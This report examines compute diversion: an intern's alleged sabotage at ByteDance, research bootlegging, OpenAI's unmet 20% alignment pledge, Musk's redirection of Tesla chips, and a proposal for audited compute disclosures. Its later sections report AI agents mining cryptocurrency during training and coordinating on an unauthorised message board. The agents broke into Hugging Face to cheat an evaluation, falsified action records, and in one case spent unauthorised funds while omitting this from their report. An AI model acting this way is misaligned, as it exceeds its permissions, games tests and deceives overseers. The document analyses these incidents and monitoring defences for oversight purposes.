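ByteDance accused the doctoral intern of sabotage, not of using its computers for his own projects. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company says he tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with the allocation of resources. The project belonged to its commercialisation technology team. ByteDance says the tampering disrupted that research but did not affect its official projects or the rest of its business. It dismissed him in August.

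ByteDance then sued him in Beijing's Haidian District court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies and employees often sue each other, but a case against an intern for such a sum is unusual (Insurance Journal, 2024). Rumours had put the damage at thousands of GPUs or millions of dollars, which ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated", according to Firstpost. As of late November 2024, the court had accepted the case but not decided it, so the published account is only ByteDance's accusation.

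Days later, a paper on image generation with the intern as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. ByteDance's commercial products and technology department had published it with Peking University, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*. Whether or not the accusation is true, a researcher with that record would not normally attract suspicion by working on large training jobs.

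Chip-hour accounting would probably miss this kind of harm. If somebody corrupts a colleague's training run, the scheduler still records the hours under the colleague's approved project, and the run looks like any of the day's many failed jobs. An employer can find out why the hours were wasted only by examining who changed the code.

### Bootlegging

Staff who run projects without approval often mean to help their employer. Management researchers call this bootlegging. *Path dependency in unplanned R&D* (Augsdörfer, 2004) defines it as research that motivated staff organise secretly, without official authorisation from the responsible managers, but for the company's benefit.

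His main example comes from the drug company Beecham, where a senior researcher read in 1982 about a membrane filter designed for dairy products and fruit juice. He asked his manager to let him try it on a problem in extracting a compound from fermentation broth, and the manager refused. The researcher and his team secretly worked on the idea for twelve months, with help from the filter's supplier, and the company later invested tens of millions of pounds in a plant that used the technology. In an AI lab, the equivalent would be a researcher who tests a rejected training method on the team's chips and mentions it only if it works.

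To find out how common this was, Augsdörfer did 123 interviews at 57 companies in England, France and Germany. At each company he tried to question both the head of research and a bootlegger. He found that 5–10% of the researchers in a laboratory bootlegged, for about 5–10% of their working hours. Multiplying the two gives between 0.25% and 1% of all research time. He chose the companies arbitrarily and warns that his figures have no real statistical value. He also noticed that people liked to show off by exaggerating, so the true share may have been smaller.

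*Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014) found much more. It studied a single multinational, given the pseudonym Neptune, where researchers had to declare how they spent their time on official projects and managers audited the declarations. The survey went to all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the company's technical career ladder, and 238 gave complete answers. In 2010, these respondents estimated that in 2007 they had spent an average of 14% of a typical week on unofficial side projects outside their work plans, with answers ranging from nothing to half their time.

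These figures differ by more than a factor of ten, and the methods probably explain much of the gap. Neptune's respondents were senior specialists who had been at the company for almost 20 years on average, so they had more freedom than a typical researcher. "Unofficial side projects" is also a milder and broader description than secret research. Neptune's survey was anonymous because people in earlier interviews feared that senior managers would find out and punish them, whereas Augsdörfer's interviewees had to admit to bootlegging face to face. On the other hand, Neptune's staff had to recall how they had spent their weeks three years earlier.

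The Neptune survey found that staff bootlegged even though the company already had a form of accounting, which managers checked. Partway through the study, Neptune introduced stricter selection and evaluation of early-stage ideas. The time people reported spending on side projects then fell, typically by about a sixth. There was no comparison group, so the new rules may not fully explain the drop.

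Staff could also benefit from bootlegging. For a researcher with a strong record, raising the share of time spent on it from 14% to 23% was associated with a 17% higher chance of the top innovation rating, which affected pay and promotion. People who increased their bootlegging after the rules tightened were less likely to get that rating. Neptune therefore forbade side projects but, at least some of the time, rewarded the people who ran them.

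These figures are shares of working time, which may differ from shares of compute. If researchers' experiments hold 2,000 of the 10,000 chips in the cluster described earlier, and unofficial work uses chips in proportion to time, Augsdörfer's upper figure of 1% would come to 20 chips. Neptune's 14% would come to 280, almost as many as the invented project used. But the chips would be spread over many people's small jobs, and most of those people would be trying to improve the company's models.

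The proportion could easily be too low or too high. Launching a job on 256 chips takes a researcher little more time than launching one on eight, so a few bootleggers could use much more compute than their hours suggest. Augsdörfer found that most bootlegging was cheap because people used time and equipment they already had, though the publisher's description of his 1996 book mentions hidden projects of more than half a million pounds. The proportion could also be too high, because a scheduler records chip use automatically, whereas Neptune's managers had to rely on what people wrote about their own time.

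Bootleg projects are hard to tell from approved ones early on, when stopping them would save the most. In Augsdörfer's interviews, the two looked very similar at first because both began with small experiments or reading, often with a manager's silent consent. At one engineering company, 40% of bootlegging was feasibility work for future proposals, 34% was improvement of existing products or processes, and 20% was help for colleagues in trouble. Only 5% went to new products or processes and 1% to pure science. At an AI lab, most of these jobs would accurately be described as "experiment" in the usage records.

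A company can also approve a project after staff have begun it. Companies told Augsdörfer that they had developed 26 of the bootleg projects further, or expected to, although he cautions that they tended to tell him about their successes. If a lab approves a project in June, an auditor who looks in July may see nothing wrong with the hours the project used in March. To spot the diversion, the auditor needs to know the date of the approval.

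### What detected cases leave out

Four known cases show that employees have mined cryptocurrency on their employers' machines, even inside a nuclear weapons centre, but they give almost no idea how often this happens. Four cases would imply about eight miners if employers catch half of all miners, and about 400 if they catch one in a hundred.

The mix of known cases is just as unreliable. Suppose 100 employees mine cryptocurrency on company chips, another 100 run private AI experiments, and employers catch 20% of the miners but only 1% of the experimenters. The public would hear of 20 miners and one experimenter and conclude that mining was nearly the whole problem. These rates are invented, but the real ones probably differ in the same direction, because mining is much easier to recognise.

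The number of cases found also depends on how hard someone looks. The NSF Office of Inspector General cautions in its 2018 report that its figures on research misconduct cover only the allegations that come to its attention. For some years it searched for plagiarism itself, which pushed the numbers up. It received 84 allegations of plagiarism or intellectual theft in the 2013 financial year, when it ran the last of these searches, and 38 the year after. The number then rose to 67, so the searches were not the only influence. Still, an AI lab that began comparing job descriptions with the code behind them should expect a jump in the number of mislabelled jobs it finds, even if its staff had not changed their behaviour.

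Some bootlegging research has the opposite bias, toward successful projects. A bootlegger whose idea worked has good reason to talk about it, as does the company that profited, whereas criminals hide their successes as well as their failures. Criscuolo and colleagues surveyed a whole group of researchers partly to avoid the selection bias that would come from studying only known bootleg projects.

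None of these cases involves an employee of a frontier AI developer running a large private training job on the company's chips, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. CSIRO is a public agency and went to the police, whereas a private company can dismiss someone without announcing it. ByteDance confirmed its intern's dismissal about two months after it happened, when the story was already circulating. A frontier lab would have even more reason to keep quiet, since admitting that an employee had trained a model unnoticed would worry customers and investors. The lab might also not know about the job if the employee had recorded it as an ordinary experiment.

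An anonymous survey like Neptune's could produce a first estimate without waiting for anyone to be caught. It would have to ask about chip-hours rather than working hours, and count projects meant to benefit the company separately from private ones. People training a model to take with them when they leave would be the least likely to answer honestly, so the survey would measure bootlegging much better than theft.

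## Executives who redirected compute: OpenAI's alignment pledge and Tesla's chips

An executive who controls the allocation of chips doesn't have to hide a diversion from managers, as the employees who mined cryptocurrency did, because the executive's own order makes the use approved. In the two best-known cases, OpenAI's leaders reportedly withheld computing power that the company had publicly promised to safety research, and Elon Musk had Nvidia send chips reserved for Tesla to another of his companies. Journalists revealed both cases, relying on anonymous staff for the first and Nvidia's internal documents for the second.

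### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The summary at the top of the post set a four-year target for solving the problem but gave no period for supplying the compute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had run the company's alignment research, led the team. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

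OpenAI promised a fifth of only the compute it had already secured, and its fleet was about to grow enormously. The South China Morning Post left the words "to date" out of its report, so readers could easily think that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it would have for four years. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it did not promise the compute to that team alone.

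In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Kahn then reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024).

The sources said OpenAI's leaders set compute budgets every quarter and gave Superalignment far less than 20%. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects between budget meetings, but leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious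 ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and may all have shared a grievance. Leike, however, complained under his own name that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". The sources disagree about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, Superalignment mostly lost an influential advocate, but if the team was always short, OpenAI may never have budgeted the compute it promised.

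In April 2026 Tech Brew cited a more precise figure from the New Yorker, which reported that the team got around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. The hardware's age matters if the percentage refers to the number of chips rather than total computing power. If the oldest chips were half as fast as the average chip, for example, 2% of the chips would supply only about 1% of the computing power.

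### How much compute was 20%?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The word "secured" is ambiguous too, since a company can secure chips by signing a contract long before they arrive.

An example with assumed fleet sizes shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 H100-equivalents for the year from July 2023 and the fleet then tripled every July, reaching 2.7 million in the fourth year. The electrical power of its data centres grew at roughly that rate between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Suppose also that by July 2023 OpenAI had already signed contracts for the 200,000 chips due a year later. Over four years, at 8,760 hours a year, the whole fleet would supply about 35 billion chip-hours.

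| What the pledge might mean | Chip-hours in the first year | Chip-hours over four years | Share of the fleet's four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the July 2023 fleet for three years, then 17% | 9 million | 175 million | 0.5% |
| 5% of the July 2023 fleet each year | 44 million | 175 million | 0.5% |
| 20% of the July 2023 fleet each year | 175 million | 701 million | 2% |
| 20% of all chips running or on order in July 2023 | 175 million | 1,752 million | 5% |
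| 20% of the whole fleet as it grows | 175 million | 7,008 million | 20% |

Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge, alignment research would get forty times as much compute as under the least generous. The reading closest to the wording is probably 20% of the July 2023 fleet each year. By the fourth year, that would be 20,000 of 2.7 million chips, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while alignment's share of its compute fell by 96%, from 20% to 0.7%.

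The 1–2% that The New Yorker reported is far below what most of these readings require in the first year, but it's about what the team would have received if OpenAI had planned to deliver nearly all the compute in the fourth year. Nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI's leaders had such a plan, and disbanding the team after ten months makes one less plausible. Still, on that reading OpenAI has until July 2027 to fulfill the pledge, and in the example its whole fleet could supply the full four-year amount in less than three days.

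OpenAI could have made its promise easy to check by stating it as a quantity. In the example, 20,000 H100-equivalents running continuously provide about 44 million chip-hours a quarter. Anyone with access to the usage records could then have seen a shortfall by October 2023, although they would still have had to agree on which jobs counted as alignment research.

### OpenAI's response and later disclosures

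OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment on the missing compute, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike's criticism. They thanked him and said that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to emphasize testing the models OpenAI was developing much more than theoretical methods for making future models safe. That could explain why they moved compute away from Superalignment, though the passages Kahn quotes don't mention the 20%.

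OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment team's researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes defended the change in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. The move made the pledge harder to check. While the team existed, an auditor could at least start from its budget. Now somebody has to decide which of the research arm's computing jobs are alignment work. Tech Brew reports that Altman told the New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and many ordinary experiments could pass as safety-adjacent.

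The figure of 20% came up again in August 2026, when *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs. If that means a job of 100 chip-hours now takes 120, monitoring uses a sixth of the total. This is no evidence that OpenAI kept its pledge, which was for research into controlling future systems, whereas monitoring makes today's work safer to run.

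Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in California in spring 2026, was about whether the company had betrayed its founding as a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman testified that he believed he was completely trustworthy. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not settle how much compute Superalignment had received.

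### Tesla's chips

Musk runs Tesla, a public company with many other shareholders. He also controlled X, formerly Twitter, and the AI developer xAI. In December 2023, Nvidia staff wrote in an internal memo that he was putting X ahead of Tesla by "redirecting 12K of shipped H100 GPUs" from Tesla to X. CNBC revealed the memo on 4 June 2024. In exchange, Tesla was to get 12,000 H100s that X had on order for January and June, according to Reuters' summary of CNBC's story, *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla to X* (2024).

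CNBC calculated that the exchange delayed more than $500 million worth of processors by months, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X*. That works out to over $41,000 a chip.

In late April 2024, Musk had just told investors that Tesla was running 35,000 H100s and expected to have 85,000 by the end of the year. DatacenterDynamics' *Elon Musk told Nvidia to ship thousands of GPUs reserved for Tesla* reports that Nvidia staff wrote, in emails seen by CNBC, that what he said about Tesla's spending "conflicts with bookings", and that they thought the same of a post he had made on X.

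Musk responded within hours of CNBC's story, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). He wrote that Tesla had "no place to send the Nvidia chips" where it could switch them on, and that without the exchange they would have sat unused in a warehouse. He said an extension of Tesla's Texas factory was almost complete and would hold 50,000 H100s for training its self-driving software. Those chips would take Tesla from 35,000 to the 85,000 he had forecast, which makes his explanation plausible. But Tesla might have been able to house 12,000 chips elsewhere in the meantime, for instance by renting space in another company's data centre.

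Because X gave Tesla the same number of chips later, what Tesla lost was time. Suppose half the replacements came one month late and half came six months late, and that Tesla could have run all the chips from the start. With about 730 hours in a month, the loss is

6,000 × 730 + 6,000 × 4,380 ≈ 30.7 million chip-hours.

At the $2-an-hour rental price assumed earlier, that is worth about $61 million, roughly an eighth of the $500 million in the headlines. If Musk is right that Tesla had nowhere to plug the chips in, Tesla's loss was smaller and possibly zero. X still benefited from getting its chips early, and an independent company in Tesla's position could have asked X to pay for the earlier delivery.

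Tesla's compute accounts would not have shown the diversion. The chips never reached Tesla's data centres, so they were missing from both its available chip-hours and its recorded use, and the two totals would still have matched. An auditor would have had to compare Tesla's orders with its deliveries to find it.

### The shareholders' lawsuits

Between 24 May and 13 June 2024, Tesla shareholders filed three derivative suits in Delaware, suing on the company's behalf. The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual shareholders filed the last one, nine days after CNBC's story. They accuse Musk of breaching his duties to Tesla by diverting microchips to X and xAI, hiring Tesla's employees for xAI and using Tesla's data there, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026). They also accuse the directors of failing to oversee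 him. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024) reports that the complaint calls it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competing company and divert resources to it with his board's evident approval.

The shareholders want a court to make Musk give up his stake in xAI, among other remedies. He and the directors deny the allegations and say Tesla has thrived under him, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Delaware judge accused of bias reassigns Musk cases*.

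No court has decided who is right. On the day the pension fund sued, holders of 63% of Tesla's shares voted to move the company's legal home to Texas and to require shareholders to bring such suits there. On 13 April 2026 a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David, enforced the new rule and dismissed all three cases. The shareholders appealed a month later (Price, 2026, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*). In September they asked the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*).

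If they lose, they may be unable to sue at all. Texas lets companies restrict derivative suits to shareholders with at least 3% of the stock. Only Musk owns that much of Tesla, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). Tesla accepts that Delaware law governs the substance of the claims, but Texas courts would apply their own procedures, and lawyers don't know whether the 3% rule counts as procedure. Texas lawmakers first proposed the rule almost a year after the suits began. If it applies, only Musk, who redirected the chips, could sue over them as a shareholder.

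### Who could see the change, and who could act

Neither case required anyone to falsify a record. OpenAI's quarterly budgets could have listed Superalignment's allocation accurately, and Nvidia's memo described the exchange plainly. To find a problem, a reviewer would have had to compare the budgets with the pledge, or the exchange with Musk's duties to Tesla's shareholders.

| | OpenAI's pledge | Tesla's chips |
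|---|---|---|
| **Supplier** | Could measure total use, but probably not each team's share | Saw the exchange and doubted Musk's public figures |
| **Board** | Could ask for the budgets and dismiss the chief executive | Could ask about the exchange and set conditions |
| **Shareholders or investors** | Had no published allocation to check | Could sue once CNBC had reported the exchange |
| **Staff** | Saw their requests refused and could complain or resign | May have noticed that a delivery had not come |

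Nvidia had the clearest view of the Tesla exchange, but it had little reason to challenge a customer who was buying tens of thousands of its chips. It declined to comment on CNBC's story. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the memo in a letter to Tesla's board about Musk's conflicts of interest. The letter could embarrass the board, but the board did not have to act on it.

The boards had more power. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board while leading Superalignment, so one director knew about the pledge in detail and could have asked for the figures. If the source who says the shortage began in the team's first months is right, his board seat did not prevent it. OpenAI's directors used their strongest power when they fired Altman, but they had to reverse the decision within days, and Sutskever lost his influence inside the company. Tesla's directors could have made Musk justify the exchange before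 it happened, and the lawsuits accuse them of failing to oversee him.

Shareholders can also get internal records, because Delaware law lets them demand a company's books. Michael Perry, one of the Tesla plaintiffs, did so in March 2023, before he sued over Musk's sales of Tesla stock, and had to sign a confidentiality agreement. But a shareholder has to know what to ask for, and the documents that exposed the exchange of chips were Nvidia's rather than Tesla's.

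OpenAI's staff saw the most and took the largest personal risk by talking. Departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company stood to lose their vested equity, and Kahn's sources said they stayed anonymous to protect that equity and their jobs. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers say this will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while the company defends the decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

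### Reallocation as ordinary management

Executives reallocate compute all the time, and there are good reasons to let them. Nobody at OpenAI could have known in July 2023 what the best use of its chips would be in 2027. A fixed share can also leave scarce chips idle, as Ai2 found when it gave important projects their own GPUs. In the example above, 20,000 chips for a team of 25 would have been 800 chips per person. The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale it up with vast amounts of compute, so it would have needed most of its compute late in the project.

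Musk's defence is similar. He argues that chips in a warehouse are no use to anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction* reports that Boris Feldman, who represents Tesla's other directors, warned that the court risked becoming "a corporate nanny" that supervises every business decision if the claims about Musk's outside projects went ahead.

The argument that a guaranteed share of compute would go to waste is weak in OpenAI's case, because the Superalignment team kept asking for more compute and being refused. A guaranteed share also doesn't have to sit idle. Runway lets other jobs borrow reserved chips that their owners aren't using, and OpenAI could have done the same with the team's chips.

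The argument about flexibility is better, but OpenAI could have announced in early 2024 that it was cutting the share and explained why. Instead, outsiders kept believing in a commitment that, by Kahn's account, the company wasn't keeping. If OpenAI had regularly published how it used its compute, that belief would have been harder to sustain. Whether this was a diversion depends on whether the executives were free to set the pledge aside. OpenAI made the pledge in a blog post and named nobody who could enforce it.

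Tesla's case differs because the chips went to another company. When a manager moves chips between two projects at one company, the same shareholders bear the loss and get the gain. Tesla's shareholders had no stake in X through their Tesla shares, and Musk was on both sides of the exchange. Directors with no interest in X could have approved the exchange in advance, after checking whether Tesla had nowhere to install the chips and whether X should pay for receiving chips early. Tesla would then have had a record to show its shareholders when CNBC reported the exchange.

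## AI agents that used compute for purposes nobody assigned

Musk, OpenAI's executives and the employees who mined bitcoin all chose to divert chips. AI agents have also used compute for unapproved purposes, and in the best-documented cases no person told them to. An agent works with permissions from a staff member or a project, so the scheduler charges any job it starts to that person's or project's account. Often the agent doesn't need to start a job, because it can run code inside one that staff have already approved. It then uses that job's chips, and the scheduler records nothing new.

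### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

ROME is an open-source agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 model, that writes software and carries out other multi-step tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' paper, describes how they trained it. During reinforcement learning, the agent was scored on tasks it attempted in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could run code and use software tools.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some was probing the internal network. The team first suspected a misconfigured server or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, the team compared the times of the alerts with its records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the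 agent was running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had taken the steps that caused it.

The agent used GPUs meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had approved and none of its tasks called for. The team calls this a side effect of reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain how mining could have improved the agent's scores. The evidence is also consistent with the agent having run someone else's program that contained a hidden miner.

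The team says the mining took compute away from training and raised costs, but does not say how many GPUs it used, how many hours it ran, how much it cost or what any coins were worth. ROME is good evidence that an agent can divert compute during training, but it does not show how much.

Network traffic exposed the mining, as it did at the Russian weapons centre. A scheduler would have correctly listed the GPUs as assigned to an approved training run. Software that measures how busy the chips are might not have helped either, because mining in the idle gaps of reinforcement learning would make the job look more efficient. Mining that displaced training would slow the run, but taking 20 chips from a 1,000-chip job would slow it by only about 2%, which is easy to miss among the delays from crashes and waiting.

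### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model carried out most of the activity. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

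*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the number of agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of the agents used a message board that agents had set up without permission. These 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

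OpenAI acknowledges that the message board let agents pool computing power from separate evaluations. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected information and access for the group. One wrote in its reasoning that the agents had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

Wijk and colleagues found that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. It also had other agents recruit agents that were low on budget into experiments that could make the recruits fail their own tasks. Compute that OpenAI had approved for one task thus went to a project that agents had organised among themselves.

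A cap on each task does little to limit a project like this. With a hypothetical budget of 50 chip-hours each, 700 agents could put 35,000 chip-hours into a joint project without any of them exceeding its limit. Activity fell sharply partly because many runs ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and partly because the agents were not getting useful results.

A rough estimate suggests that the agents used very little compute in total. Their transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Assuming 5 million tokens for each of the 1,200 agents and a price of $10 per million tokens, their work would have been worth about $60,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 30,000 chip-hours, or about a minute of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Even if the true figure were a hundred times larger, it would be less than two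 hours of the fleet's work, which is too little for anyone to find by checking the company's totals.

### How long it took to notice

Agents had begun leaving messages for each other during training, two months before the attack. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
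| 4 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage of an internal software service |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board after OpenAI had rebuilt the service |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion |

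The alert came 68 days after the first note and 11 days after agents set up the new message board. Some staff had seen warning signs within about two weeks, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered. Poor escalation therefore accounts for much of the delay.

OpenAI credits the discovery to its cybersecurity monitoring, which flagged unusual activity involving credentials, and does not mention compute records playing a role. The closest thing to a usage signal was the outage on 4 July, when the volume of agent activity overloaded a service. The security team rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the message board, and the evaluations resumed.

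OpenAI also has software that monitors models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down before acting, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment after studying the incident, so the software might do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour.

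In another case, on 26 June, an OpenAI agent needed funds for a training task on a cryptocurrency test network and spent coins from an account it had no permission to use. The coins had no monetary value. The agent's final report left out where the funds came from, and OpenAI did not discover the incident until 25 September, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

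METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

### Why the totals still balance

Suppose OpenAI had set aside 10,000 chip-hours for an evaluation, and agents used 4,000 of them on a joint project of their own. These figures are invented.

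| Chip-hours | In the accounts | What the chips did |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned tasks | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Agents' own project | 0 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **10,000** |

When agents use a recorded job's compute for another purpose, the accounts show no unexplained compute, and there is no false job description for a reviewer to catch. In July, OpenAI's staff launched an evaluation and presumably recorded it as one, and the agents departed from its purpose only after it had started. Approving and classifying jobs when people submit them would not have caught this, so somebody also has to check what agents do while a job is running.

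Checking that is expensive. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to review, far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They estimate they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits in six days, several times the rough estimate above for the work being checked. They also warn that their analysis agents made errors.

Agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were all small tests. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Someone with that access might be able to alter usage records, so an auditor would want a copy stored where agents cannot change it.

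OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the monitor raises the alert immediately, a 1,000-chip job would use 500 chip-hours by that deadline, compared with 264,000 over the 11 days between the new message board and the July alert.

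Breaking the total down by model would not have solved the problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 7 August. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

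These changes were a response to new rules, not a sign of diversion. They mean that OpenAI can track which kinds of model its GPUs are working on from week to week. But such a breakdown would have counted the July agents' compute towards the research model that staff were testing.

### The growth of internal inference

Agents working for a company's own staff use internal inference, which is growing very fast. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, at the prices the company charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. According to Willison (2026), the company's chart shows median use close to zero in February and about $150 in June. He guesses that use rose steeply from late July because staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a more expensive model.

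OpenAI says that median token use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, because it cannot exceed 100%.

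At $2 per chip-hour, $7,000 a day would pay for about 146 chips running 24 hours a day. The real number is probably lower, since customer prices also cover costs other than chips. Still, two researchers spending that much could use nearly as much compute as the hypothetical 300-chip project, and their usage would be normal for the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers. When the median was near zero, a few hundred dollars of unexplained use a day would have been much easier to spot.

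People also have less time to watch each agent. OpenAI reports that its research organisation now gets 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Some of this work is done by subagents, which other agents start. If a subagent worked on something unapproved, its compute use would presumably be counted under the researcher who launched the first agent. Unless a log links each agent to the jobs it starts, an auditor would have to ask that researcher, who might not know that the subagent existed.

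Before the July incident, OpenAI was monitoring the chain of thought for a large majority of its internal coding-agent use, so this work had more protection than the evaluations that went wrong. But if the monitored share stays the same, unmonitored use grows as fast as total use. With 90% coverage, a researcher whose use rose from $150 to $600 a day would have $60 of unmonitored inference a day, up from $15.

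## The AI Futures Project's plan for published compute accounts

In November 2026, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop, published a plan that includes a log linking each agent to the jobs it starts. They want every frontier developer to publish regular accounts of what its chips were doing and to let an independent auditor check them. They call these accounts Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

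The plan is mainly about what companies tell the public, and much less about staff misusing chips. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow the development of more capable AI, which they call pacing, by moving compute away from capabilities research. Without checked accounts, a company could promise this and quietly do something else, as OpenAI reportedly did with its 20% pledge. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They published the plan quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail".

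### What each company would log

A company would keep one database of everything its chips do. Each entry would give the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window, plus further details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who is responsible | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets, the jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
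| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The user's access key | The same details, plus any research jobs it launched |
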